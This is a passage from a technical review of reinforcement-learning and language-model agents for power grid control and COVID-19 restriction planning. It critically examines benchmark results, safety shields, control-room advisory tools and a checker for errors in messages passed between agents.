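In 2019, RTE, the French transmission operator, started a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network. Since the second contest, entrants have used RTE's open simulator, Grid2Op. At each step, an entrant's controller receives the state of the grid and chooses an action, and the simulator calculates the new flows. By default, a controller can change at most one substation and one line per step, and then has to wait before changing the same equipment again. The run ends if a load or generator is cut off.

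The first contest used a grid with 14 substations. In 2020 the organisers moved to grids with 36 and then 118 substations, and added an opponent, a program that disconnects lines without warning. In 2021 controllers could also call for human help, and in 2022 and 2023 they had to manage a generation mix with very little fossil fuel.

Learned controllers won most of the contests, but simple methods came close. The runner-up in 2022 searched through 314 preselected switching actions without any learning, and the third-place team chose from 1,000 randomly selected line switches combined with redispatch. de Mol and colleagues observe that the successful entries typically combined expert rules, learned agents and trial runs of candidate actions in the simulator. Teams were therefore commonly checking actions before taking them well before anyone presented this as a safety shield.

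Without the opponent, the contest rules match what van der Sar and colleagues call N−0, because the controller need not prepare for any failure. In their tests, a single learner that combined the best settings they had found kept the 14-substation grid running 97% of the time when no line failed unexpectedly. A learner trained to face an opponent kept it running less than 9% of the time when one was present.

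### One agent for each zone

The contests treated the grid as a task for one controller, but real grids have several operators, and even one operator may divide its network among control centres. Marchesini and colleagues presented MARL2GRID-TR at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference as the first multi-agent benchmark for both switching and redispatch. They developed it with transmission operators, including RTE.

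The benchmark divides each grid into zones whose substations strongly affect one another and have fewer links to other zones. It uses three agents on the 14-substation grid, four on the 36-substation grid and eleven on the 118-substation grid. On the smallest grid, the agents have 61, 55 and 89 switching actions, which makes 298,595 joint actions. On the largest, one agent has 65,706 switching actions, and the eleven together have about 2 × 10³⁰ joint actions.

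Users can let every agent observe the whole grid or only its own substations, with some shared information about the lines between zones. At each five-minute step, random events such as storm damage happen first. The agents then act together, and the simulator applies any planned maintenance and calculates the new flows. A full run lasts 28 days on the two smaller grids and a week on the largest. The score is survival, the fraction of the run that passes before part of the grid becomes disconnected or demand goes unmet.

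The main switching test used the 14-substation grid, which has planned maintenance but no opponent. MAPPO did best. It is a multi-agent version of PPO, a standard learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Across two years of test data, the grid survived on average for 79% of the 28-day run under MAPPO, or about 22 days. It survived for 38% under a single PPO agent that observed the whole grid, 18% with no action, and only 4% under QPLEX, another multi-agent algorithm. MAPPO had done poorly at voltage control in the 2021 inverter tests, so success on one grid task is weak evidence of success on another.

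Marchesini and colleagues take the gap between 0.79 and 0.38 as evidence for dividing up control, but the single agent may have been a weak baseline. In the earlier RL2Grid tests, they gave PPO a list of 50 preselected switching actions on the same grid, and its survival reached 0.74 by the end of training. With an added rule to take no action while all lines were below 95% of capacity, it reached 0.99. These are training results and not directly comparable with the two-year test, but they suggest that a good list of actions and a simple rule can matter more than the number of agents.

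The same kind of rule that made a single controller safer hurt the multi-agent version, whose survival fell to about 0.2. Marchesini and colleagues think the rule left the agents too few chances to practise coordinated changes.

### What happened when the agents had to respect limits

All the agents in MARL2GRID-TR share two safety limits. The supply limit allows no unmet demand and no disconnected parts of the grid. The overload limit sets a fixed cap on a count that accumulates over the run. Each step adds the number of lines above capacity plus the number that the simulator has disconnected after a long overload.

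Marchesini and colleagues trained MAPPO with a Lagrangian method, which raises the penalty while the agents exceed a limit. Survival fell from 0.79 to 0.19 under the supply limit and to 0.04 under the overload limit. The single agent's survival fell to 0.04 and 0.01, respectively. Only one of these four results matched the result of doing nothing. The agents with the supply limit tended to settle on a single switching change that gave the lines more spare capacity, but this change was not enough to keep the grid running for a month.

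The safety costs looked better, and Marchesini and colleagues call them promising. But a low cost is weak evidence of safety when the grid fails early. A survival of 0.04 is about 27 hours. A grid that fails on the second day adds no overloads over the remaining 26 days, so its total may be lower than that of a grid that runs all month.

For example, suppose the limit is 50 overloads. One policy causes 20 overloads in 27 hours and then a blackout. Another causes 60 in 28 days and no blackout. The first policy meets the limit and the second breaks it, even though the first caused about 18 overloads a day and the second about two.

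Every run that ends early has broken the supply limit, because runs end early when demand goes unmet or a disconnection occurs. Average survival is 0.19, so at most 19% of runs can have reached the end, and at least 81% broke a limit that was supposed to be absolute. The average cost can still look small because each run stops at its first failure. Counting every step after a blackout as a violation would remove this distortion.

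The single-agent tests in RL2Grid were even less encouraging, because the constrained learner overloaded lines more severely than the unconstrained ones did. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made the task so difficult that the learner never found a good policy.

### Failure at switching, partial success at redispatch

On the 118-substation grid, MAPPO's survival on the switching task was close to zero. The agents rarely changed the grid's layout and did not create enough spare capacity to cope with failures.

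Marchesini and colleagues give four reasons for the failure on larger grids. Relieving lines in one zone can overload distant ones. Agents that observe only their own zone cannot easily connect a late, shared penalty with their own actions. Very few of the many possible switching sequences are useful, so agents that explore by trial and error hardly ever find one. Finally, mistakes are hard to undo, because a switch triggers a waiting period and a long overload disconnects a line. A few bad early actions can leave the grid in a state that no later action can fix.

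The RL2Grid results help to separate these reasons. On the 118-substation grids, a single PPO agent never exceeded a survival of 0.28, even though it observed the whole grid, chose from a much shorter list of actions and had no other agents to coordinate with. Either the list lacked the actions it needed, or recovering from mistakes on a large grid is hard enough on its own to make the method fail. Better communication between agents would probably not solve the problem alone.

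The agents did better at redispatch, where each additional generator adds one more number to choose instead of doubling the options. Agents in the zones controlled renewable output and batteries, while another agent adjusted the other generators across the whole grid. Average survival was 0.67 for a single PPO agent and 0.58 for MAPPO, a multi-agent algorithm. MASAC, another multi-agent algorithm, averaged 0.25, below both doing nothing (0.29) and a simple rule that reconnected lines whenever possible (0.34).

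The single agent needed about 10 million training steps to reach that score, and after 3 million it was still behind MAPPO. Dividing the task therefore sped up learning but lowered the final result. These runs last a week and include sudden line failures, so 0.67 means the better controller kept the grid running for 4.7 days on average.

### A coordinator that picks one proposal

de Mol and colleagues, two of whom work for the Dutch transmission operator TenneT, put a coordinator above the agents. Their work received funding from AI4REALNET, a European project that the next section describes. While every line is below 95% of capacity, the system does nothing. When a line goes above that level, each regional agent proposes a change to its own part of the grid, or proposes none. The coordinator receives all the proposals along with the state of the grid and picks one.

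Two regions can then never make conflicting changes in the same step. The number of options also grows much more slowly, because the coordinator chooses among regions rather than among all combinations of their actions. But the system is no longer decentralised, because the coordinator needs data from the whole network, as do the regional agents in this design.

The researchers tested several versions on the 14-substation grid. In some, the regional agents learned what to propose. In others, they simulated every available action one step ahead and proposed the one that minimized the load on the most heavily loaded line. The opponent, when present, could cut any of four lines for four hours at a time and had to wait 12 hours between attacks. The table gives the results on unseen scenarios in days.

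| Controller | Days survived out of 28, no sudden outages | Days survived out of 28, with sudden outages |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| Single learner | 23.4 | 1.8 |
| One-step search, no learning | 26.8 | 2.2 |
| One-step search in each region, learned coordinator | 27.3 | 3.2 |
| Learned regional agents, learned coordinator | 26.1 | 3.9 |

Without outages, the one-step search did nearly as well as the best system and needed no training. MARL2GRID-TR did not include such a search, but its tests were probably of similar difficulty, since doing nothing gave almost the same survival in both studies. MAPPO's 22 days fall well short of the 26.8 days from a method with no learning. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, reached 98.4% survival on a 14-substation grid with a single learner that searches several moves ahead. Agents that divide up the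 grid have yet to match the best central methods, even at this size.

Learning made more difference when lines failed. The fully learned system lasted 3.9 days, compared with 2.2 for the one-step search. The margin is uncertain because results varied greatly between scenarios and each figure comes from the method's best training run. The version that combined regional search with a learned coordinator completed only two of its ten training runs. Its simulations took about five seconds per step in training, compared with 0.3 for the single learner.

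These outages are probably much more frequent than real ones, so the 3.9 days does not predict how long a real grid would last. But the N−1 rule requires the grid to survive any single loss, however rare. A controller that usually cannot keep the grid running for more than a few days under repeated single-line outages is far from meeting this rule.

de Mol and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on 36 substations, without an opponent. The coordinated version with regional search again did best, but its results on unseen scenarios rose and fell sharply during training, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

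### A check before every action

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) adds a shield between a learned controller and the simulated grid. Like the safety layer for inverters, it predicts the result of an action before the action takes effect. The difference is that it uses the grid simulator for this, not a neural network. At each step:

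1. The learned policy proposes an action from a short list, which contains doing nothing and disconnecting any one line.
2. The shield simulates the grid one step ahead with that action and calculates the load on every line.
3. If any line would be above 98% of its capacity, the shield vetoes the action.
4. As a fallback, the controller does nothing in that step.

Suppose the policy proposes to disconnect a line, and the simulation predicts that this would load a neighbouring line to 103% of its capacity. The shield blocks the disconnection. This check works even if the policy has not learned that the action is dangerous, and it works the same way on a grid that is new to the policy.

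That is the version in Malik's appendix. The main text describes a different version, which uses a threshold of 100% and searches for the safe action closest to the proposed one. It is unclear from the paper which version produced the results.

Malik's stress test forced a line out of service on the 14-substation grid. It compared a plain learned policy, a learned policy with the shield, and a hierarchical controller with the shield. In the hierarchical controller, the learned part chooses a general change to the layout and a lower level carries it out. Each of the 20 runs could last up to 200 steps.

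| Controller | Average steps survived, out of 200 | Average peak line load | Average vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy | 50 | 121% | none |
| Policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical controller with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield helped the ordinary policy survive three times as long, but the average peak load was still 114%, above the lines' limits. Malik nevertheless describes safety as a hard rule that holds no matter how poor the policy is.

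The shield's fallback of doing nothing is a likely explanation. After a line fails, the remaining lines may already be at 120% of capacity. An action that would bring them down to 105% is an improvement, but the shield blocks it because 105% is still above the threshold. The controller then does nothing, and the load stays at 120%. Doing nothing is a safe fallback only if the grid is already safe. When the grid is overloaded, a better fallback would be the action with the lowest predicted peak load, which is how the one-step search of de Mol and colleagues works.

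The hierarchical controller did much better, but its shield intervened only about once every four runs. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the policy. The stress test cannot show how much the shield contributed, because it does not include the hierarchical controller without a shield.

The test on a larger grid is even less informative. Malik took controllers trained on 14 substations and ran them on a 36-substation grid without retraining. The test was too easy to show a benefit, since all four variants survived every step, including the plain policy with no shield. That policy had an average peak load of 88%, while the full system had a peak of 87% and about 12 vetoes per run. The runs also lasted only 200 steps, or less than 17 hours, compared with 28 days in the other studies, so they may end before slow problems appear.

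A one-step check can also miss problems that arise later. For instance, an action can look safe for the next five minutes but use up a switch that the controller will need in half an hour. Malik acknowledges that overloads that build up over several steps require a longer prediction.

The shield guards a single hierarchical controller, and Malik leaves extending it to several agents as an open problem. Two actions can each pass a separate check and still overload a line together, so the shield would have to simulate the joint action. If that failed, it would have to select which proposals to reject, and with eleven agents there are 2,048 ways to accept some proposals and replace the rest with no action. A coordinator that picks one proposal avoids this problem because it leaves the shield only one action to check. Neither study tested the shield with such a coordinator.

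### What the simulators leave out

All the results in this section come from simulations with synthetic data. Grid2Op calculates one settled power flow for each five-minute step, so the whole Iberian collapse would fit between two steps. It also leaves out the detailed behaviour of inverters, along with the fast transients and protection equipment mentioned earlier.

Van der Sar and colleagues explain that the simulator also handles voltage control and the balance between generation and demand, so the agents never face the kind of failure that caused the Iberian blackout. This limits what a shield can guarantee. In these tests, the same simulator produced both the shield's predictions and the actual outcomes. On a real grid, the predictions would contain errors, and an action that passed the check could still trip a power station whose protection settings were missing from the model.

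The benchmark also lacks an explicit N−1 requirement, which Marchesini and colleagues list among the features it still needs. Random outages only partly replace one, because they test the failures that happen to occur, while the rule covers the loss of any single line or generator. In the TenneT study, the opponent could attack only four of the grid's 20 lines. The 118-substation grid has 186 lines and 62 generators, so checking a single action against every possible loss would take 248 extra power-flow calculations. Checking every action of the agent that has 65,706 would take about 16 million.

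Scores based on survival can favour less secure controllers. Zetto and colleagues compared a full list of 203 switching actions, including doing nothing, with a list of 82 that kept only N−1 secure ones. Their learner did better with the full list. If no line fails unexpectedly during a test, the controller can benefit from layouts that depend on a single line, and its score doesn't reflect the risk.

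Marchesini and colleagues nevertheless report clear interest from operators, who struggle to handle the growing number of options with their existing tools. They propose starting with more offline simulation, safety filters and shadow mode, in which a system runs on live data but nobody carries out its decisions.

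## Learned controllers and language-model agents in grid control rooms

A few AI systems have moved from simulators into control rooms. Operators work with an energy management system, software that collects measurements from across the grid and estimates its current state. An AI tool connected to this system may run in shadow mode alongside the operators, give advice they can ignore, or send commands itself. Nearly all the systems in this section run in shadow mode or give advice.

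### The Jiangsu prototype

*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype installed in the Jiangsu provincial control centre of State Grid, China's largest network company. The software exchanges data with the energy management system every five minutes. A learned policy then takes less than 20 milliseconds to choose settings that should keep voltages in range and reduce losses without overloading any line. The developers trained the policy offline and updated it periodically with newer data.

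The only live part of the trial was its data, which came from the running grid. Diao and colleagues base their results on numerical studies of snapshots, each a record of the whole grid at one moment. Their summary doesn't mention the prototype sending any command to a power station, with or without an operator's approval. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that the system ran alongside the operators.

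Later publications don't show a move to autonomous operation. Di Shi, who helped to develop the prototype, still described practical deployment as "nascent" in 2024. *Utilization of artificial intelligence for voltage and reactive power control* (2026) may be an exception, since its full title ends with "and its operational results". It deals with generators whose voltage settings engineers calculate for the worst conditions. These settings leave most of the adjusting to transformers and other devices, which wear out as a result. Learned control also acts on real equipment in laboratories. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, are testing AI controls for inverters and batteries there, according to the laboratory's *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady*.

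### Imitation instead of reinforcement

*Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a more detailed experiment, which also used data from the Jiangsu control centre. The experiment took 10,433 snapshots from January to March 2020 and treated each as a grid with a voltage or line flow outside its limits. The controller sets the voltage at every power plant, and a simulator calculates the result. If a limit is still broken, the controller tries again.

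In the first experiments, which used reinforcement learning, the penalties for violations hardly mattered, and the agent seemed to learn almost everything from the steps that succeeded. Training failed when a successful step earned a reward of zero, even when the penalty closely reflected the size of each violation. It worked when a successful step earned 1,000, even when every failed step received the same penalty.

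Zhou and colleagues therefore tried training without the failures and without reinforcement learning. They ran random settings through the simulator, kept about 20,000 steps that had fixed the grid, and trained a neural network to reproduce them. This is imitation learning, but the examples were random settings that happened to work rather than the actions of experienced operators. The table gives the results on 1,000 snapshots held out for testing.

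| Controller | Snapshots not fixed | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 13 | 12.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, with some randomness | 16 | 2.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, best guess only | 22 | 1 |
| Imitation learning | 21 | 1 |

Imitation learning did about as well as reinforcement learning, trained faster and needed no reward function. But random guessing fixed more snapshots than either. Trying a dozen random settings on real power stations would be unacceptable, but a computer could try them in a simulator and pass on only the one that worked. As with the one-step search in the switching studies, much of the benefit may come from having a good simulator.

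About 13 of the failures probably could not have been fixed by changing plant voltages alone, since 1,000 random attempts to do so also failed. In the others, the controller chose badly, and the experiment included no fallback. The test was also fairly easy. None of the snapshots came from summer, and Zhou and colleagues split them at random, so a test snapshot could come from the same afternoon as several training snapshots.

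### Tests on a model of the New England grid

Engineers at ISO New England, which runs the transmission grid in six US states, worked with Di Shi to study two questions that operators ask about learned control: what happens if the grid model used in training is wrong, and what happens if the grid's layout changes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report mostly favourable results in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*. Despite the title, all the tests were simulations.

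For the first question, they trained controllers on models with incorrect line impedances (resistance and reactance combined) and tested them on the correct model. In the hardest case, every line's impedance was off by up to 20%. The controllers still corrected the voltages, usually in one step, but were worse at reducing power losses. These tests used a 14-bus grid and a synthetic 200-bus grid, so they provide no direct evidence about New England.

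The layout tests used the New England model, which has about 21,000 buses. The researchers reduced these to about 1,200 by merging buses joined only by circuit breakers. They trained a controller on 20 selected outages, each removing one or two elements, and tested it on ten new outages. The controller removed every voltage violation in one step in all 5,000 test scenarios.

This is encouraging, but 30 outages are a small sample. A model with 3,400 branches has 3,400 possible single-branch outages and almost 5.8 million possible pairs. In some training and test cases, the outage itself fixed the voltage problem before the controller acted. The errors in the first test were also mild, because they changed numbers in the model without leaving out any equipment. During the Iberian blackout, by contrast, the protection settings of individual plants mattered a great deal.

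The reward that Shi, Zhang and colleagues describe covers voltages and, in some versions, losses or the number of devices moved. It does not penalise overloaded lines, so a controller could fix the voltage by overloading a line and still score well. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar trade-off. In tests with operating data from the East China Grid, three learned controllers solved every frequency problem but left lines overloaded in 68, 86 and 16 cases.

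Controllers may also use equipment more than necessary. On the 200-bus grid, a controller with no incentive to limit adjustments changed the settings of all 17 adjustable transformers in 26% of cases. Adding a reward for each device left unchanged reduced the number of changes.

The Jiangsu and New England studies are mainly evidence about single controllers. Shang, Yang and colleagues (2021), some of them from the same State Grid research institute as the Jiangsu developers, did train decentralised agents as well as central ones. Those agents adjusted line flows in planning scenarios for the neighbouring province of Zhejiang.

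### Tools that advise operators

Software that recommends switching actions is already in use. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found such tools partly developed and operational at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, with savings of up to $100 million. NESO still considers the technology early-stage.

The Dutch grid operator TenneT uses a tool called GridOptions. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes it as a way to relieve overloaded lines up to a day ahead. It finds a range of switching plans by optimisation, without a learned agent, and shows how each would affect the grid. The control-room operator picks a plan, or none, and arranges the switching by telephone.

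*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a control-room test with all eight of the tool's users. Four operators completed 11 small tasks without help, and the other four needed some assistance. Three operators then worked on broader tasks and rated their workload at zero on a scale of 0 to 100. The eight users' trust in AI tools was moderate, at 69 out of 100.

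These results show that the operators could use the tool, but not that it improved their decisions, because the test didn't compare working with and without it. A workload of zero suggests that the tasks were much calmer than a real emergency. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the tool never gave poor advice during the test, so it is unknown whether the operators would have noticed bad advice.

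### AI4REALNET and AINETUS

The European project AI4REALNET, which helped to fund that test, runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million. Its partners include TenneT and the French operator RTE. The European Commission's CORDIS record of the project, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, lists three levels of automation under study: full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full control by AI.

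The project's grid assistant, AINETUS, advises operators. According to *AINETUS*, a presentation by the project's coordinator, Bessa, reinforcement learning agents trained in the Grid2Op simulator propose actions, and a separate program warns the operator when it predicts that an agent is about to fail. The proposals and warnings appear on one screen, and the operator decides what to do. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* adds that the assistant should also alert the operator when the available data are too poor for it to work alone.

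A failure predictor is useful only if operators keep paying attention to it. Suppose it gives a false alarm in 5% of five-minute steps and the agent really fails once a week. The operator would receive about 14 false alarms a day, or about 100 for every real failure, and might reasonably start ignoring the alarms. Finding out what rate operators can tolerate requires testing with them.

Most such tests are still to come. By September 2025, the project had defined 62 performance indicators, 12 scenarios and procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust, but its report to the Commission gives no results from operators. Of the project's publications listed on CORDIS, only the GridOptions study has a title that describes a test of a tool with its users. The partners planned to connect the AINETUS components on a computer at RTE in April 2026. LF Energy (2026), the open-source foundation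 that hosts AINETUS, still presented it as decision support, with Grid2Op for training and validation, in the announcement of a talk scheduled for September.

### Checking the messages between agents

An operator who approves every action can stop a bad one, but if several programs pass results to one another and act every few minutes, another program may have to check the actions instead. In *GridAnchor*, Bahi and Masrur (2026) built such a checker and tested it on a simulated rural network with 97 buses, wind and solar plants, and batteries.

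Three agents run in sequence every 15 minutes. A forecaster predicts demand and renewable output at each bus. An estimator combines this forecast with a few meter readings to work out every voltage. A dispatcher uses both results to set the batteries and decide how much renewable output to cut. The dispatcher is a language model trained to copy an optimising controller. It has only 0.83 million parameters, while the models behind commercial chatbots are many thousands of times larger.

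The agents pass on plain numbers with no indication of uncertainty. Bahi and Masrur count a number as a hallucination if it is wrong by more than a set tolerance, such as 0.01 per unit for a voltage. GridAnchor looks for these errors before anything happens on the grid:

1. It compares the agents' numbers with the meter readings and a simplified model of the grid.
2. A neural network gives each number a suspicion score, based mainly on the mismatches.
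3. A statistical test decides which scores are high enough to flag.
4. GridAnchor replaces flagged numbers with safer values and runs the later agents again.
5. If the dispatcher's message is still suspicious, GridAnchor repairs the action with a projection like that of the safety layer for solar inverters, but with the devices' own limits included.

The test in step 3 compares each score with scores from correct numbers on earlier days:

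p = (1 + number of earlier scores at least as high) / (1 + number of earlier scores)

If 4 of 999 earlier scores were at least as high as the new one, p is 0.005. GridAnchor tests about 300 numbers at each step, so flagging every p below 0.05 would produce about 15 false alarms per step. It therefore loosens the threshold as the number of suspicious results grows. A single odd number is flagged only if its p is about 0.0003 or less, while ten are flagged if each has a p of about 0.003 or less.

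Bahi and Masrur first calculated a safety margin for step 5 of 0.0017 per unit, using correct voltage estimates. In trial runs, this covered only a third of the errors when GridAnchor had to change an action, because the voltage estimates were much worse at those moments. They raised the margin to 0.0067, which covered 96% of such errors in the final test.

Without deliberate faults, the dispatcher sent a wrong message in 0.38% of steps, or about once every three days. Most of these messages misreported how much renewable power the dispatcher was cutting, and GridAnchor caught all of those. In 17% of the forecaster's messages, at least one figure was off by more than the tolerance. GridAnchor caught only 27% of the wrong demand figures, since an error at one bus hardly affects any meter.

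To study rarer failures, Bahi and Masrur corrupted the agents' messages about 126 times per run over 16 simulated days. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Protection | Voltages outside the band | Faulty actions carried out | Renewable energy cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0700% | 37.7 | 30.1 MWh |
| Power-flow simulation to detect errors, then repair | 0.0002% | 0 | 32.2 MWh |
| Repair applied to every action, no error detection | 0 | 0 | 50.0 MWh |
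| GridAnchor | 0 | 0 | 32.7 MWh |

GridAnchor's protection clearly helped. In the worst unprotected case, the dispatcher made a mistake in units that pushed seven buses above the voltage limit, to as much as 1.067 per unit. With GridAnchor, the same step ended at 1.043. But an ordinary power-flow simulation combined with the same repairs did almost as well as the neural network, and the difference was not statistically significant. Repairing every action was just as safe but wasted about 50% more energy.

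Checking messages between agents also prevented less harm than one might expect. In the closed-loop simulations, only three of the 257 faults inserted into the forecaster and estimator led to an unsafe action. Most unsafe actions came from errors in the dispatcher's own output, which a check on the final action could catch.

GridAnchor came close to its target false-alarm rate of 5% only when no fault was present, wrongly flagging 5.07% of correct numbers. The rate rose to 16.7% when another number in the same step was wrong. An engineer investigating an incident would therefore get the least reliable flags when they mattered most, although GridAnchor named the agent responsible in 82% of faulty steps. Bahi and Masrur also warn that a large language model may fail in different ways from their small one.

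### Language-model agents for grid studies

Most language-model agents in the power sector do planning work, where engineers have time to check an answer before anyone acts on it. Before a wind farm or data centre connects to the grid, for example, engineers have to work out whether the lines can carry the extra power, including after a failure. In *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment*, Huang, Kapoor and Louise (2026) describe a system that their company, Grid Agents, made for these studies. The language model chooses which calculations to run, conventional software computes every number, and engineers make the decisions.

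They tested it on 519 tasks, on networks of up to 9,241 buses. To pass, a system had to give the right answer and run the right calculation on the right version of the grid, which they checked from its recorded work. Their system passed 516. The best language model without tools got 48% of the answers right, and no such model passed a task on a network with more than 39 buses. A general coding agent with added power-system tools and instructions had an overall score of 99.4%, compared with 99.9% for the company's system. Access to proper calculation software therefore seems to matter much more than the specialised design.

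The company was testing its own product, and none of the 519 tasks was a full multi-stage connection study. In a separate test of five projects, an N−1 check confirmed that the agent's network upgrades cleared every overload the projects caused. But its designs were expensive. In one case, the agent's own plan cost $481 million, compared with $160 million for a plan made with an optimiser.

Three failures in 519 tasks is an error rate of about 0.6%. An engineer reviewing a connection study has a good chance of finding such an error. At the same error rate, a live controller that made a decision every five minutes would make between one and two mistakes a day. The comparison is rough because the tasks are different, but it shows why a good planning score is not enough for live control.

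Developers have mostly limited control-room assistants to supporting human operators. Fraunhofer's GridCompanion helps German control-room staff with analysis but does not intervene in grid operation, according to the engineering association VDE (2026). *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes another assistant, GAIA, as explicitly advisory, with human dispatchers making the final decisions. In a pilot in the Chinese city of Pinghu, dispatchers on the local distribution network worked with an AI model called Qihang. China Daily (2025) quotes one dispatcher as reporting 30% less time spent finding information, but this is the company's own figure and measures speed rather than safety.

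Transmission operators are also preparing to use language models for their own studies. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents a way to connect language-model agents to grid simulation software. It requires human oversight and a traceable record of the work, and outlines how to evaluate the agents.

GridDebugAgent comes closer to controlling a grid, though only in simulation. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) explains that the agent can change generator settings, switch lines and cut demand. It recalculates the power flows after each action and stops when no limit is broken or after 50 attempts. In one example, it disconnected a line, found that the voltage was too high at two buses, and lowered the generator settings to correct it. On a live grid, the agent would have to work out the whole repair in a simulator before changing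 any equipment.

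## Setting COVID-19 restrictions across regions

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to decide how far to close schools and workplaces and how much travel to allow, often separately for each region. Researchers have trained agents to make these decisions in simulated epidemics. As on a power grid, one agent's choice affects the others. But a restriction takes weeks to show its full effect, and nobody can measure the number of infected people as directly as a grid operator measures voltage.

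### An epidemic as a learning problem

Most of the simulators are compartment models, which divide the population into groups and calculate how many people move between them each day. The basic version has three groups: susceptible people (S), who can catch the disease, infected people (I), who can pass it on, and recovered people (R), who can do neither. In a population of N people, the daily changes are:

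change in S = −β × S × I / N

change in I = β × S × I / N − γ × I

change in R = γ × I

Here β (beta) is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were still susceptible, and γ is the share of infected people who recover each day. This γ is unrelated to the discount factor, which has the same symbol.

Suppose β is 0.4 and γ is 0.2. Early in the epidemic, when almost everyone is susceptible, the number of infected people grows by 20% a day and doubles about every four days. A restriction that cuts contacts by 60% lowers β to 0.16. Recoveries then outnumber new infections, and the number of infected people falls by 4% a day.

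To turn this into a learning problem, researchers give each region an agent that chooses the restrictions for the next day or week. The simulator calculates the new numbers in each group, and the agent receives a reward such as:

reward = −(w₁ × illness + w₂ × economic loss)

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much economic loss is acceptable to prevent a given amount of illness. The studies of restrictions below all reward the agents for health, the economy or both. None uses the constrained Markov game, which would keep a limit such as hospital capacity separate from the reward.

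The argument for using learning is that there are too many possible plans to simulate them all. *Planning Multiple Epidemic Interventions with Reinforcement Learning* (Mai, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) counts 8⁵² possible plans for a year, or about 10⁴⁷, when three measures can each be on or off each week. Government advisers usually simulate a handful.

### When a neighbouring region does nothing

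Suppose two regions of ten million people each start with 1,000 infected residents. Region A cuts contacts by 60% and region B does nothing. Without travel between them, A would have about 420 infected people after three weeks and B about 46,000.

Now suppose that 5% of B's infected residents are in A on any given day, and ignore A's own travellers. The daily change in A becomes:

change in A's infected = 0.16 × (A's infected + 0.05 × B's infected) − 0.2 × A's infected

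On the first day, the number of infected people in A still falls, by 32. But B's epidemic keeps growing, and after three weeks A has about 1,900 infected people, more than four times as many as without travel. A would then have to cut contacts by 77% just to stop the number from rising.

Khatami and Gopalappa (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning framework for controlling infectious disease outbreaks*, studied a learner that sets lockdowns in one of two jurisdictions. With no travel between the two, its best policy cut contacts by 50% for 62 days and by 25% for 46 days, and hospitals never exceeded their capacity. With 10% travel from a neighbour that had no restrictions, the learner needed 57 days of 75% cuts, the strictest level available. When the neighbour copied its policy, the results were about the same as with no travel.

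In this model, the harsher lockdown and the milder policy cost about the same in lost output. A day at the 75% level costs 60% of a normal day's output, so 57 days cost about 34 days' output, and the milder policy also costs about 34. The neighbour's inaction changed the severity of the restrictions more than their economic cost.

Only one region in the experiment was learning, and its neighbour either did nothing or imitated it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether two learning regions would cooperate or each wait for the other to bear the burden.

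### What joint policies achieved in simulation

Libin, Moonens and colleagues (2020), in *Deep reinforcement learning for large-scale epidemic control*, tested whether districts do better by planning together. Their model simulates pandemic influenza, not COVID-19, across 379 districts in Great Britain. It uses four age groups and census and commuting data, and it roughly reproduced the two peaks of the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

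Each week, a district can open or close its schools. It has a budget of up to six weeks of closures, which is a hard limit because the simulator keeps schools open once the budget is used up, even if the policy's action is to close them. The reward is minus the number of new infections and includes no penalty for missed schooling.

Libin and colleagues first checked the learning method on single districts. An epidemic in one district lasts at most 25 weeks, so there are about 33 million possible schedules, and a computer can try them all on a simplified version of the model. The learned policies matched the best schedule in every district they tested. Comparing a policy with every possible schedule is an unusually good check, but it is impossible for a large group of districts.

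Libin and colleagues then trained a joint policy for 11 closely linked districts in Cornwall and Devon. Although they describe the districts as agents, a single "super-agent" received the data from all 11 and decided for each. QMIX, a more decentralised multi-agent method, was unstable during training. They compared the joint policy with 11 policies that were trained separately and run side by side. Over 1,000 simulated epidemics, the joint policy prevented more infections, especially when the virus spread more slowly. They plot the gain but don't state its size. Some of it may not come from coordination, because the separate policies were trained on isolated districts and then tested on connected ones.

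*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) applied a system called the AI Economist to COVID-19 in the United States. It had many more agents than the previous study, but weaker links between them. Each of the 50 states and Washington, D.C. has an agent that sets the strictness of its restrictions on a ten-level scale. Another agent, for the federal government, sets direct payments of up to $55 per person per day. Payments reduce the economic loss from a closure, so they can lead a state to set stricter restrictions.

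The researchers fitted the simulator to 2020 data on restrictions, deaths, unemployment and federal payments. They compared the learned policies with the real ones, run in the same simulator from March 2020 to April 2021. The learned policies were stricter at first and relaxed sooner. They led to fewer deaths but higher average unemployment, and the federal government's score, which combines health and the economy, rose by 4.7%. Scores improved for 33 of the 51 state-level agents. The other agents' scores did not improve, partly because subsidies fell from $630 billion to about $35 billion.

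In this simulator, the virus does not spread between states. The states affect one another only through the federal payments, so the study is about how a central government can steer regional ones and provides no evidence about the lax-neighbour problem.

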